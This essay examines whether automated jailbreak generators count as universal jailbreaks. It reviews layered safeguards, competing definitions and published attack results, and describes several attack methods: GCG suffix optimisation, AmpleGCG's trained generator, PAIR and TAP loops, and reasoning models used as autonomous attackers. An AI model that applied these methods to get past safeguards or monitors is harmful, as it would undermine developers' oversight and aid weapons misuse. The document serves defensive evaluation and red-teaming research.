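# Automated jailbreak generators: can a reusable attack procedure count as a universal jailbreak?

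## Jailbreaks, safeguards and why defenders care most about universal ones

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help that its developer's safeguards are meant to block. The familiar kind is text that someone posts online and others paste around their own questions. Since 2023, researchers have also built jailbreak generators, which are programs that write a new jailbreak for each harmful request they are given. In PAIR and TAP, the best-known examples, a language model writes and revises the prompts sent to the model under attack, called the target model.

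Companies that build the most capable models focus most on what they call universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every harmful question in some field. An automated jailbreak generator does not fit this label neatly, because although each prompt it produces may fail on the next question, the user can run it again to get that answer.

### What a jailbreak has to get past

By 2026, developers protected frontier models with several safeguards at once. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained Claude Fable 5, released that June, to decline dangerous requests, ran classifiers during each conversation and analysed patterns of misuse afterwards. Anthropic also listed access controls in a follow-up post. It expects each layer to fail sometimes and relies on the combination.

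Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. A jailbreak defeats it by putting a request in a form that the training covered poorly. This layer is weak against people who make an effort. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested thousands of automatically composed attacks on ten chemical-weapons questions, and 86% succeeded against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet whose only safeguard was refusal training. They had first removed prompts that failed even on a model with no safety training, so the figure covers attacks that the model could at least understand.

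A classifier is a separate model that scores an exchange and blocks it when the score passes a threshold. When Sharma and colleagues put one classifier on the input and another on the output, the success rate dropped below 5%. A single input must now look harmless to the classifier and still let the target model work out the real question and answer it in full. Attackers found a weakness in that first design, because an answer can look innocent when it is read without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore built a classifier that scores the answer together with the question. They also added a probe, a detector that takes very little compute and works on the numbers the target model computes internally as it writes. The probe screens all traffic first and sends about 5.5% of it on to the larger classifier. The whole system refused 0.05%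 of ordinary traffic in a month-long trial.

Anthropic also sets the threshold with room for error. Fable 5's classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past them still unlocks only harmless requests. The company calls this the safety margin. The drawback for users is that the classifiers refuse some of their coding questions.

Refusal training and classifiers act during a conversation, while monitoring works on stored traffic, so an attacker who already has an answer may still face consequences. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the company's aim as making jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and detecting and shutting down any that get through. Anthropic keeps customer data for 30 days for this purpose, a change it says has hurt its standing with customers.

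Account enforcement acts on the user. Developers can restrict who gets a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model but has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. Developers can also investigate people who repeatedly set off the classifiers. The wording of a prompt doesn't directly affect this layer. Attackers are exposed by the number of failed attempts they make before succeeding, which matters a great deal for a program that works by trial and error.

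Developers guard some categories of harmful request more heavily than others. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, gave an example from his team's work. On one model, the team took about five hours to find a jailbreak for the biological requests the developer had chosen to guard, and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. When he gave the talk, some time after GPT-5's release, the team had broken every model it had tried. Davies said that hours of expert work are a crude measure, but his figures are useful because, unlike a developer, he has no product to defend.

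### Why one working answer is not enough

A bespoke jailbreak works on one request but may not work on another. A universal prompt is a fixed text or template that works on most harmful requests in a domain, with only the request itself changed.

The usual statistic, attack success rate, can hide the difference. It is the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, on which an attack succeeds, and these two shares can differ. The 86% that Sharma and colleagues measured is a share of attempts. With classifiers running, a few attempts in every hundred still succeeded, but no single fixed way of rewriting a question succeeded on all ten questions. Questions also differ in difficulty. In the same researchers' bounty programme with human attackers, more than 30 of the 113 submitted reports contained a reasonably detailed answer to the easiest question, and only four contained one for the hardest.

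Defenders care about coverage because they worry about untrained people making chemical or biological weapons. Someone without training faces a long series of technical steps and needs guidance at most of them, so a jailbreak that yields only one good answer leaves them stuck at the next step. According to Sharma and colleagues, a model would make a serious difference to such a person only if its answers were reliable, covered the vast majority of the questions that come up, and were specific enough to act on. The answers must be reliable because a novice cannot tell a wrong one from a right one.

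The researchers modeled this argument as a project with N steps in sequence, where the attacker gets a detailed answer at each step with probability 0.6 and a partial answer otherwise. They took 0.6 from their most successful red-teamer, who got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions. If only detailed answers count, the chance of getting one for every step is 0.6 to the power N, which is about 8% for five steps and 0.6% for ten. At 0.95 per step, the chance for ten steps would be about 60%. The researchers' own version gives some credit for partial answers, and they still estimate that the safeguards could cut the help an attacker gets by several orders of magnitude when there are many steps.

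They present this as an illustration, and it makes the defence look stronger than it is because it treats the steps as independent. An attacker who has found something that works at step three will often find that it works at step four, and a universal jailbreak is the extreme case of that dependence. The argument also suits weapons projects better than cyberattacks, where a single answer may do the damage. Anthropic's draft scheme for rating jailbreak severity accordingly lets a reviewer raise the rating of a narrow technique if it uncovers a critical flaw in widely used software.

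### Four definitions side by side

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets past safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and extracts highly detailed harmful information. They say such a jailbreak in effect turns the model into one with no safeguards.

In June 2026 Anthropic sorted jailbreaks into three grades. A minor jailbreak only gets into the safety margin, a narrow harmful one unblocks some specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unblocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic drew these distinctions in response to an incident in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. The US government reacted by imposing export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone for more than two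 weeks. Anthropic graded the finding as minor, arguing that weaker models could do the same things. It was assessing its own product, but outsiders can repeat the comparison with other models.

Davies distinguishes universal jailbreaks from a model saying something toxic once. He describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information, which lets a user carry out a process that takes many exchanges with the model.

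The only definition with a numerical threshold comes from the research organisation FAR.AI. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as universal when it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber.

| Source | What the jailbreak is | Coverage it needs | Answers it must produce |
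|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, January 2025 | A prompting approach, possibly automated | The vast majority of queries in one domain | Highly detailed and specific |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | A prompt | An entire class of harmful behaviours | Behaviour that the classifiers exist to block |
| Davies | A recipe | The many exchanges that a harmful process takes | Harmful and accurate |
| Timm and colleagues, July 2026 | A fixed combination of techniques | Over 75% of test requests in at least one domain | Compliant, on topic, with at least half of the expected harmful content |

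Anthropic's and FAR.AI's thresholds for a universal jailbreak differ more than their similar wording suggests. Anthropic's tests require a strategy to answer every question on a short list. In the bounty programme, a strategy had to answer all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Cunningham and colleagues required answers to all eight of their questions, even though their paper restates the definition as "a majority" of queries. A strategy that answered seven of the eight would fall short of Anthropic's threshold, but the same share on FAR.AI's test would easily pass. Cunningham and colleagues record near misses separately, calling an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it answers more than five of the eight questions, which means at least six, or 75%. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on their final system and found one high-risk vulnerability and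 no universal jailbreak.

Because the question sets and grading differ, one organisation's count can't be converted into the other's. FAR.AI's threshold is probably also stricter than it looks, since its automated graders missed 23.6% of the genuine jailbreaks in a hand-labelled sample. A technique with a measured success rate of 75% likely succeeds more often than that. Even so, "no universal jailbreak found" is a weaker assurance when one unanswered question disqualifies an attack.

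### A prompt, or a way of making prompts

Definitions also differ on what kind of thing a universal jailbreak is, even among Anthropic's own publications. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes "a generalized technique" that works whatever the input prompt, and contrasts it with narrow jailbreaks that depend on the particular question. The company's June 12 statement refers to "a jailbreak method", while its June 30 post says that "a prompt" unblocks the class of behaviours. The June 30 wording is from a diagram caption, and the same post later includes the question of how many tasks one "jailbreak technique" works for, so the caption is probably loosely worded rather than a change of policy.

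For most attacks, it makes no difference whether "universal" describes the prompt or the technique, because the technique is a template and the template is the prompt. For a generator, the choice decides whether the attack counts as universal. Each prompt it produces depends on the question it was given, so the prompt is narrow by the bounty programme's description, but the generator may work on many questions, which fits the same page's description of a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues lean towards the wider reading, since their definition includes the words "potentially automated". They also added up each red-teamer's results across all of that person's reports, reasoning that real attackers combine jailbreaks.

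Anthropic applied a stricter standard when awarding prize money. Its web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which shares its title with the paper, reports that 339 people spent a week in February 2025 trying to get a guarded model to answer eight chemical-weapons questions. The company offered $10,000 to the first person to get all eight answers and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. Four entrants got all eight. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. The borderline one needed substantial changes for some of the questions, and its finder had to supply parts of the answer to the last one. Having to supply parts of the answer is a sound reason to mark an attack down, because a novice could not do it. Having to make changes is a weaker reason, because a generator is built to do that work, which would otherwise take a person time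 and skill.

FAR.AI's test excludes most generators by design. Timm and colleagues score fixed variants, each a set combination of techniques applied unchanged to every request, and exclude "dynamic" methods, which revise an attack using the target's replies. A fixed variant may still use a language model to rewrite the request once, provided that model never sees the target's reply. PAIR and TAP use the replies, so they fall outside the test. The researchers exclude dynamic methods because of their cost, but say they can be especially effective against the best-defended models. Their finding of no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol therefore covers only fixed attacks. Results from Cunningham and colleagues hint at what other methods might achieve. Their bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version of the classifier system, but expert red-teamers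 outside the programme found one with considerable effort and automated tools.

Suppose no single prompt works on most harmful requests in a domain, but a program can write a working prompt for most of them. Does the person running the program have a universal jailbreak? How little money and skill must the program require, and through what kind of access must it work, before a developer should defend against it as one?

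## What it means for a procedure, and not a prompt, to be universal

People can use the word "universal" to make three different claims, and it helps to separate them before setting limits on money, skill or access. Each claim concerns one target model and a set of harmful requests in one domain. Below, W(p, r) means "prompt p gets the target to answer request r usefully", ∃ means "there is", and "most" means any agreed share, such as FAR.AI's 75%.

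- The shared-prompt claim: one template works for most requests. ∃t, for most r: W(t(r), r), where t(r) is the template with the request filled in.
- The existence claim: for most requests, some prompt works. For most r, ∃p: W(p, r).
- The procedure claim: one procedure finds a working prompt for most requests within a budget. ∃G, for most r: given r, G finds a p such that W(p, r), at a cost of at most b.

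The shared-prompt claim implies the procedure claim, because pasting each request into a template that works for most requests is already a procedure, and it takes one message per request. The procedure claim implies the existence claim, because a procedure can't find a working prompt that doesn't exist.

Neither implication holds in reverse, as an example with safes shows. Suppose a thousand safes each open to a different six-digit code, chosen at random, and an alarm sounds after 20 wrong tries. Every safe has a code that opens it, so the existence claim is true. But a thief with 20 tries per safe will open almost none of them, so the procedure claim is false. Now suppose the manufacturer stamped each safe's code on its underside. A thief who knows this can open every safe on the first try, so the procedure claim is true, although no single code opens more than one safe. A jailbreak generator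 is like the second thief if it can work out from a request, or from the target's replies, which prompt will succeed.

The procedure claim needs two conditions that the logical notation leaves out. The attacker must have the procedure or be able to build it with limited effort, and it must work on requests that weren't used to build it. Without these conditions, the procedure claim is logically equivalent to the existence claim. If every safe has a code, there is a list that pairs each safe with its code, and looking up codes in that list is a procedure that opens every safe. In this sense, even the first thief has a procedure. The first condition excludes it because nobody has the list, and compiling it would take hundreds of thousands of tries per safe.

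### A proof that stops at existence

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues mathematically that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. If so, every model protected by such a set has a jailbreak, and an attacker learns little from knowing that one exists. NIST, the US standards institute where Vassilev works, publicised the proof in June 2026 after a peer-reviewed journal published it.

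Vassilev adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Chaitin's version concerns Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a string. As *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) summarises the result, a sufficiently strong formal system cannot prove that a string's complexity exceeds a certain threshold.

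Vassilev applies this to the prompts that a policy blocks. There are infinitely many of them, since anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt with harmless words, but only finitely many programs of length n or less, so some blocked prompts can't be the output of any program that short. Suppose a checker could verify this about a particular blocked prompt. Then a small program could go through every prompt and every possible proof until the checker accepted a pair, and print the prompt. That program needs only about log₂ n bits to store the number n, plus a fixed amount of code, so for large n it is much shorter than n. It would print a prompt that no program of its length can print, which is a contradiction. For large n, the checker can therefore never verify that a blocked prompt is this complex.

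This result is weaker than the conclusion Vassilev draws from it. The truth that the checker cannot establish concerns how complex a prompt is, not whether it is harmful, and the policy already blocks that prompt. Vassilev then concludes in one sentence, without further argument, that some prompts evade the policy. A system that refused every input would also satisfy the theorem, but nobody could jailbreak it, so the conclusion needs some assumption about the system's usefulness. The conclusion may well be true for the more ordinary reasons Vassilev also gives, mainly that language offers endless ways to disguise an intention.

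Even if we fully accept the conclusion, it says only that "for every set of guardrails, some prompt defeats it". This is weaker than the existence claim above, because the prompt might get an answer to only one request. It also gives no method for finding the prompt, as Vassilev points out. NIST's announcement says that breaking a model is "just a matter of finding the right prompt", but finding it takes most of the effort, and a generator automates that search. Because a prompt can exist without being easy to find, Vassilev advises defenders to keep looking for weaknesses and fixing them until "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". In the terms used here, he accepts that the existence claim will stay true and hopes to make the procedure claim false.

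*Mission Impossible* (2024) contains a theorem that comes closer to the procedure claim because it limits the attacker's power. The attacker can push the model's output only a fixed distance towards harmful answers, and the chance of a jailbreak rises with the ratio of harmful to safe answers available to the model. However, the theorem assumes that the attacker can find prompts that produce this push. Experiments would have to show whether a real attacker can find them, and with how much effort.

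### Random guessing and hired experts

The procedure claim is weak because, given enough attempts, it is true of almost any model. If each random attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^N, which approaches certainty as N grows. If q is one in a million, five million attempts have a more than 99% chance of at least one success, so random guessing would count as a universal jailbreak.

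If any reusable procedure counts as a universal jailbreak, then so does hiring an expert. The UK AI Security Institute's team needed about five hours to break one model's best-guarded category, and anyone with money can pay a specialist for a day. Every model that anyone can break would then have a universal jailbreak, and the label would no longer distinguish strong safeguards from weak ones.

The objection works only because the claim has no stated limits. A usable definition would specify the target model, the domain, the budget per request, the user's skill and kind of access, and a success threshold. A procedure would then be universal if a user with that skill and access, staying within the budget, gets usable answers from the model to at least the threshold share of requests in the domain, including requests that nobody used in building the procedure.

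A message budget rules out random guessing. With 20 messages per request, a guesser with a one-in-a-million chance per message succeeds on about one request in 50,000. The budget should cover money and time as well as messages. It should also list the resources needed to build the procedure separately from those needed for each use, because many users can share only the former.

Specifying both the user's skill and budget accounts for the case of a hired expert. If the user is the expert, the procedure is universal only for users with expert skill. If the user is a novice who pays the expert, the fee counts towards the budget, and the expert must also be willing to help with something like a nerve agent, a condition that doesn't apply to a program. Skill also includes filling gaps in the answers and checking them, which a novice can't do.

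Access covers what the attacker can see and do. Someone using a chat product sees only text, while someone with an open-weight model, whose internal numbers anyone can download, can calculate exactly how each change to a prompt affects the reply. Some methods can't run without those numbers.

The success threshold decides how many requests "most" means, and FAR.AI and Anthropic already set it differently.

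Extra budget, skill or access can't hurt an attacker, who is free to ignore it. A procedure that is universal for a novice with 20 messages is therefore also universal for an expert with 2,000. This means testers can report the least demanding combination of budget, skill and access at which a procedure passes the threshold, rather than just a yes or no. A developer can then ask whether that combination describes any attacker it worries about.

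The definition could let people pick whichever conditions give the verdict they want, and a developer testing its own model has a reason to pick strict ones. The remedy is to fix the conditions before testing and use the same ones for every model. Leaving the conditions out of the definition would only hide the choice, because every test uses some budget and some tester.

### From a fixed suffix to a trained generator

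Optimised suffixes are a good first test for the definition, because the same software can produce either a universal prompt or bespoke jailbreaks. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a program that searches for a string of tokens, the word fragments a model reads, to add after a harmful request. In each round, it uses the model's gradients to shortlist replacement tokens for every position in the string, tries a batch of single replacements, and keeps the one that makes the model most likely to begin its reply by agreeing.

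To get a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues optimised one string against many requests and three small open-weight models together. They started with one request and added the next only when the string worked on all the earlier ones. The finished suffix is added to the user's request without changing it, so it is a universal prompt in the ordinary sense if it works on enough new requests. GCG can also build a separate suffix for each request. In that case, the reusable part is the procedure, which is slow. In *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023), one suffix took about 12 hours on two high-end graphics processors.

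How a suffix was made doesn't determine whether it is universal, because one built for a single request can turn out to work on many others. In *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, a 2024 workshop paper, Huang, Shah and colleagues used GCG to build 50 suffixes, each for a single request, and then tried every suffix on all 50 requests. On Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, the suffixes worked on their own requests 34% of the time, while the best single suffix worked on 88% of all the requests. On the better-defended Llama 3, the figures were 2% and 18%.

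The researchers attribute this partly to luck, since GCG's search is noisy and some runs produce much stronger suffixes than others. They also chose the best suffix after seeing its results, which inflates the number. The effect mostly held in a fairer test on new requests, though. A suffix from their improved method, IRIS, which also suppresses the model's internal signal for refusal, worked against GPT-4o on 82% of the original requests and 76% of 50 new ones.

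In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) found that some GCG suffixes work on many more unseen requests than others. They traced the difference to how strongly a suffix dominates the model's processing just before the model starts to reply. They used this finding to make GCG's suffixes up to five times more universal in some cases, with no extra computation. Universality is therefore a matter of degree, and testers choose the threshold for calling a suffix universal.

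A universal prompt may also be one of many variants. *Involuntary Jailbreak* (2025) reports a single prompt that worked against many leading models. It predicts that developers will easily block that exact text but have far more trouble with its innumerable variants. A person who rewords the prompt every time it stops working is following a procedure, even if each version is universal while it works.

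Some researchers have applied the word "universal" to the generator itself. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, noticed that GCG keeps only the suffix with the best score and discards thousands of others that would also have worked. They collected these discarded suffixes for 318 harmful requests and trained a language model on the pairs of requests and suffixes, so that it could write suffixes for new requests. They call this generator "universal to any harmful queries", although the suffixes differ from request to request.

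On 100 requests that were not in its training data, the generator succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat on 83% when it could try 50 suffixes per request, and on 99% when it could try 200. It wrote 200 suffixes in about four seconds. Per-request GCG had failed on more than half of these requests, even with 192,000 suffixes for each.

The share of attempts that worked was far smaller, averaging about 11 of 200 suffixes per request, or roughly one in 18. The successes were also spread unevenly across requests. With 50 suffixes, about four or five worked on an average request. If every request had been equally easy, only one or two in a hundred would have resisted all 50, but 17 did. The definition counts requests because a generator with a good average per attempt can still fail on the hard ones, and more attempts help less than the average suggests.

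The generator's advantage also comes more from trying many suffixes than from tailoring each one. One fixed GCG suffix worked on 39% of the same 100 requests. A collection of 257 fixed suffixes, tried in turn, worked on 94%, while the generator reached 99% with 257 attempts. The tailored suffixes had a clearer lead on one version of GPT-3.5, a model from another company, where 140 fixed suffixes reached 56% and 200 generated ones reached 92%.

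These results overstate what a novice would get. Liao and Sun cut each reply off at 100 tokens, so on Llama 2 they measured whether the model started to comply, not whether it finished a useful answer. On GPT-4, the generator succeeded on only three of 50 requests with 200 attempts per request, and on six with 400. By the definition above, AmpleGCG was universal for Llama-2-7B-Chat at 200 attempts per request, if starting to comply counts as success, but was not universal for GPT-4 even at 400. The phrase "universal to any harmful queries" omits both the target model and the number of attempts. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), a later version, claims higher success in fewer attempts.

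A small set of prompts falls between a single prompt and a generator. *Jailbreaking with Universal Multi-Prompts* (Hsu, Su and Chen, 2025) searches for a set in which at least one prompt works for each request. Such a set could range from one prompt shared by all requests to a list with a separate prompt for each. On unseen requests to Llama 2, the paper's set got a harmful reply to 26% with one attempt and 47% with ten. AdvPrompter, a trained generator that tailors its prompts to each request, managed 2% and 6%. But Hsu and colleagues ranked their prompts before each attack using the target's internal probabilities. An attacker who can only send messages couldn't do this, and would need more attempts to get the same coverage.

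| Attack | Target | Share of requests, smaller budget | Share of requests, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS suffixes, Huang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 73% with 1 attempt | 85% with 50 |
| IRIS suffixes, Huang and colleagues | o1-mini | 43% with 1 attempt | 71% with 50 |
| Prompt set, Hsu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 26% with 1 attempt | 47% with 10 |
| Trained generator, Liao and Sun | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 83% with 50 attempts | 99% with 200 |
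| Trained generator, Liao and Sun | GPT-4 | 6% with 200 attempts | 12% with 400 |

The rows use different requests and different ways of scoring success, so results can only be compared within a row. At a threshold of 75%, the attack on GPT-4o-mini fails with one attempt and passes with 50. The attack on o1-mini would pass at a threshold of 70% but not at 75%. These results show how the verdict depends on the conditions, but they don't indicate how current models would do, because all of the targets are old models with much weaker safeguards than those of 2026.

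### Toolkits, experts and unguarded models

A toolkit that recombines known techniques may or may not yield a universal jailbreak. Suppose it has ten techniques and allows any combination of up to three, for 175 combinations in total. If one combination works on most requests, that combination is a fixed recipe and would count under FAR.AI's test. If different requests need different combinations, a program that tries them in turn is a universal procedure with a budget of 175 messages. If a person has to choose the combination by judgement, the toolkit alone isn't a procedure in the sense used here, because it depends on the user's skill.

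A human red-teamer counts as a procedure only at that person's skill level. The most successful tester in Sharma and colleagues' bounty programme got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions, which would meet a bare-majority threshold but not FAR.AI's. This success would concern a developer much more if it came with instructions that a novice could follow. Those instructions would be a procedure at novice skill, whether a person or a program carried them out.

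Getting answers from an open-weight model with no safeguards isn't a jailbreak, even if it works for every request, because there is nothing to get past. It also can't count as a procedure for jailbreaking a guarded model, since the definition requires the answer to come from the target. But an attacker will use the unguarded model if it is good enough, so it is a useful baseline. A universal procedure against a guarded model matters to the extent that the guarded model gives better help than the attacker could get without any jailbreak.

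### The precedent from image classifiers

Image recognition researchers faced a similar question years earlier. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, often too small to notice, that makes a classifier mislabel it. Early methods computed a new perturbation for each image, but Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that one perturbation could work for most images. They call a perturbation v universal if its size is at most ξ and, for a random image x, the classifier labels x + v differently from x with probability at least 1 − δ. The limit ξ keeps the change hard to see, and δ is the largest share of images on which the perturbation may fail.

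"Universal adversarial perturbations" used 10,000 training images to find perturbations that fooled between 78% and 94% of new images, depending on the classifier. The paper contrasts these with earlier methods, which had to solve a new optimisation problem for every image with full knowledge of the classifier. Those methods were already procedures that could be run on any image, but the paper did not call them universal. It presented as new and worrying that an attacker could fool a classifier on a new image by simply adding the perturbation, with no further computation or access to the classifier.

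A generator isn't universal in this sense, and the reason applies to jailbreaks too. A fixed prompt needs no program, computation or failed attempts, so a developer may reasonably want a separate word for it. The usage later widened. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) trains a neural network to produce perturbations, but still reserves "universal" for those that do not depend on the image. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) also counts networks that take each image as input and make a different perturbation for it, arguing that "once the generator is trained, it is universal for any different input images".

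So there is a precedent for each answer. Both the fixed perturbation and the trained network require most of their work in advance, then almost no computation per image. The per-image methods that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues excluded start again each time and need access to the classifier's internals. AmpleGCG resembles the trained network. PAIR and TAP are closer to the excluded methods because they revise each prompt after seeing the target's reply, although they need only the ability to send it messages. By precedent alone, then, AmpleGCG has a better claim to be called universal than PAIR or TAP. The budget-indexed definition can admit all three, but only with a stated budget for the work done per request, and the work per image is what the image researchers cared about.

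The comparison with image classifiers has limits. In Weng and colleagues' tests with full access to the classifiers, the best fixed perturbations fooled them on 96% of images on average and the best generators on 99%, so the choice of term made little practical difference. It matters more for a well-guarded language model, where a generator may succeed even though testers have found no fixed prompt that works. A jailbreak also has to get a correct answer from the model, whereas an attack on an image classifier only has to cause a wrong label.

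### Universality and transfer

Many papers on optimised suffixes put "universal" and "transferable" in the same title, but the words describe different properties. Universality concerns how many requests an attack covers on one target model. Transfer means that a jailbreak found on one model or request works on another. A jailbreak that transfers to enough requests is universal. Transfer between models is separate, since an attack can cover many requests on one model and fail on others, or work on many models for only a few requests.

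Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their perturbations "doubly universal" because they worked fairly well across both images and networks. A perturbation computed for VGG-19 fooled each of the other five networks they tested on more than half of the images. Suffixes transfer less consistently. Those that Zou and colleagues optimised on small open-weight models succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% of the time on Claude. The researchers suggest the gap might arise because one of their source models, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's output. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* likewise found that suffixes built on Vicuna did much worse on other models. A suffix that is universal on one model may therefore rarely work on another.

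Attackers use transfer between models mostly to get around limited access. GCG needs a model's internal gradients, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish, so an attacker has to build the suffix on an open-weight model and hope it works on the target. AmpleGCG also relies on transfer when it attacks a closed model. Its suffixes transferred well to GPT-3.5 but poorly to GPT-4, which Liao and Sun attribute to GPT-4's stronger safeguards.

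A generator that learns from the target's replies can be portable even if every prompt it writes for one model fails on another, because the user can run it again on the new model to get new prompts. However, the user needs an account with each new target, and the developer can see the failed attempts.

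## Does one procedure cover most requests and return usable answers?

PAIR and TAP both work as a loop. An attacker model, which is a language model instructed to write jailbreaks, writes a prompt for the target, and a judge, usually another language model, scores the target's reply. The attacker model uses the reply and the score to revise the prompt, and the loop repeats until the judge accepts a reply or the program reaches its limit on messages to the target. The title of the 2023 paper that introduced PAIR describes jailbreaks "in twenty queries", but the models it targeted had far weaker safeguards than those of 2026.

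To count as universal, such a loop must get answers to most requests in a domain, and the answers must be good enough to act on. Researchers have measured coverage far more often than answer quality, and mostly on models without the classifiers that guard the riskiest domains.

### Reasoning models as attackers

Recent attackers need a simpler setup than PAIR did. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) gave written instructions to four reasoning models, which plan in a hidden scratchpad before they reply. With no further human help, each one held ten-turn conversations with nine target models, trying to get answers to 70 harmful requests from seven categories. Three language models scored every reply from 0 to 5. The researchers counted a request as a success only at the top score, which they reserved for guidance a layperson could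 follow.

The paper's headline success rate is 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests, counting a request as a success if any of the 36 pairings of attacker and target succeeded on it. A later update of the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) repeats the number as an overall success rate without that qualification, and a reader could easily mistake it for the chance of breaking any given model.

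The results for single targets vary much more. The four attackers together got top-scoring answers on 2.86% of requests (two of the 70) from Claude 4 Sonnet, about a third from each of Llama 3.1 70B and o4-mini, 61% from GPT-4o, 71% from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 90% from DeepSeek-V3. Only DeepSeek-V3 passes FAR.AI's 75% threshold, even though each figure is based on the best result of four different attackers.

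The pooled figure is the relevant one for someone who doesn't care which model answers, since they can run the same program on all nine. But DeepSeek-V3 is open-weight, so anyone with the hardware can retrain it to stop refusing. Its 90% figure is therefore weak evidence of what a generator adds to an attacker's options.

Two control experiments help explain the attackers' success. When the researchers sent the 70 requests directly to the targets, the average score was below 0.5. When they replaced the reasoning attackers with DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before replying, only four of 900 replies (0.4%) got the top score. In the main experiment, that share ranged from 2.3% for drug-related requests to 7.9% for cybercrime. But the researchers tested only one non-reasoning attacker, on a subset of the requests, which is weak support for the paper's conclusion that reasoning is essential.

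The attack also depended on the instructions. When the attackers were told only briefly to jailbreak the target, they didn't appear able to do it. The full instructions suggested persuasive strategies, and the attackers mostly kept to them. So the procedure is the model together with its instructions, which the researchers withheld. They describe the attack as accessible to non-experts, which is true for someone who has the instructions, but they wrote theirs after "extensive pretesting".

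Ordinary commercial models are also imperfect attackers because of their training. Qwen3 235B succeeded on only 13% of requests across all nine targets, largely because it kept revealing its plans to the target or confused its role with the target's. DeepSeek-R1 often stopped once it recognised that it had succeeded, citing ethical concerns.

### The gap between attacker and target

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested whether the relative ability of attacker and target predicts how often attacks succeed, which could help explain the spread between Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. They first retrained the attackers not to refuse. They then ran PAIR, TAP and two other attacks that imitate human red-teamers on more than 600 pairs of models, with 29 different targets. Each attack used the same 50 requests from HarmBench,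 a standard set of harmful requests, with up to 25 tries per request. A judge that played no part in the attack checked every reply, and a request counted as a success if any reply was harmful.

As a measure of ability, the researchers used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. Better-scoring attackers succeeded more often, and better-scoring targets gave way less often. To combine the two, the researchers converted each test score p into its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), and defined the capability gap δ as the attacker's logit minus the target's. The success rate then follows an S-shaped curve:

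logit(success rate) = 1.73 × δ − 0.79

These are the middle values across the targets, excluding a few that the curve fitted badly. When attacker and target score equally, δ is zero and the predicted success rate is 31%. To reach FAR.AI's 75%, δ must be about 1.1, which means the attacker's odds of answering a test question correctly are three times the target's. The best attacker in the study scored about 62% on the test. By this formula, it would reach 75% coverage only against targets that score about 35% or lower, and it would succeed on about 5% of requests against a target that scores 85%.

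This result weakens the claim that PAIR or TAP is universal against leading models, especially since the researchers favoured the attacker by taking the best of four attacks for each pair of models. The prediction also held for models that weren't used to fit it. A curve fitted to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models closely matched the results on Google's and OpenAI's reasoning models, all of which outscored every attacker.

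However, the gap for a deployed model can change, because an attacker can switch to a better attacker model whenever someone releases one, while the target stays the same until its developer updates it. Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise developers to retest deployed systems after each substantially stronger open-weight release. A better attacker model doesn't help someone who is reusing a fixed prompt.

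Test scores also don't measure how hard a developer has tried to make a model safe. Four early Llama models from Meta resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that this is because Llama 2 refuses too much, including some harmless requests, and because Meta trained the smaller Llama 3 model against attacks. Later Llama models were about as resistant as their scores predicted. Hagendorff and colleagues' results are consistent with safety training mattering a lot, because some targets of the same generation as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were far more resistant.

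A small attacker with specialised training may also do better than its test score suggests. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* describes attackers with only a billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning, that jailbroke much larger models. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may miss such gains, but note that attackers trained against one model often transfer poorly to newer ones. Retraining the attacker on the new target would add to the cost of building the procedure.

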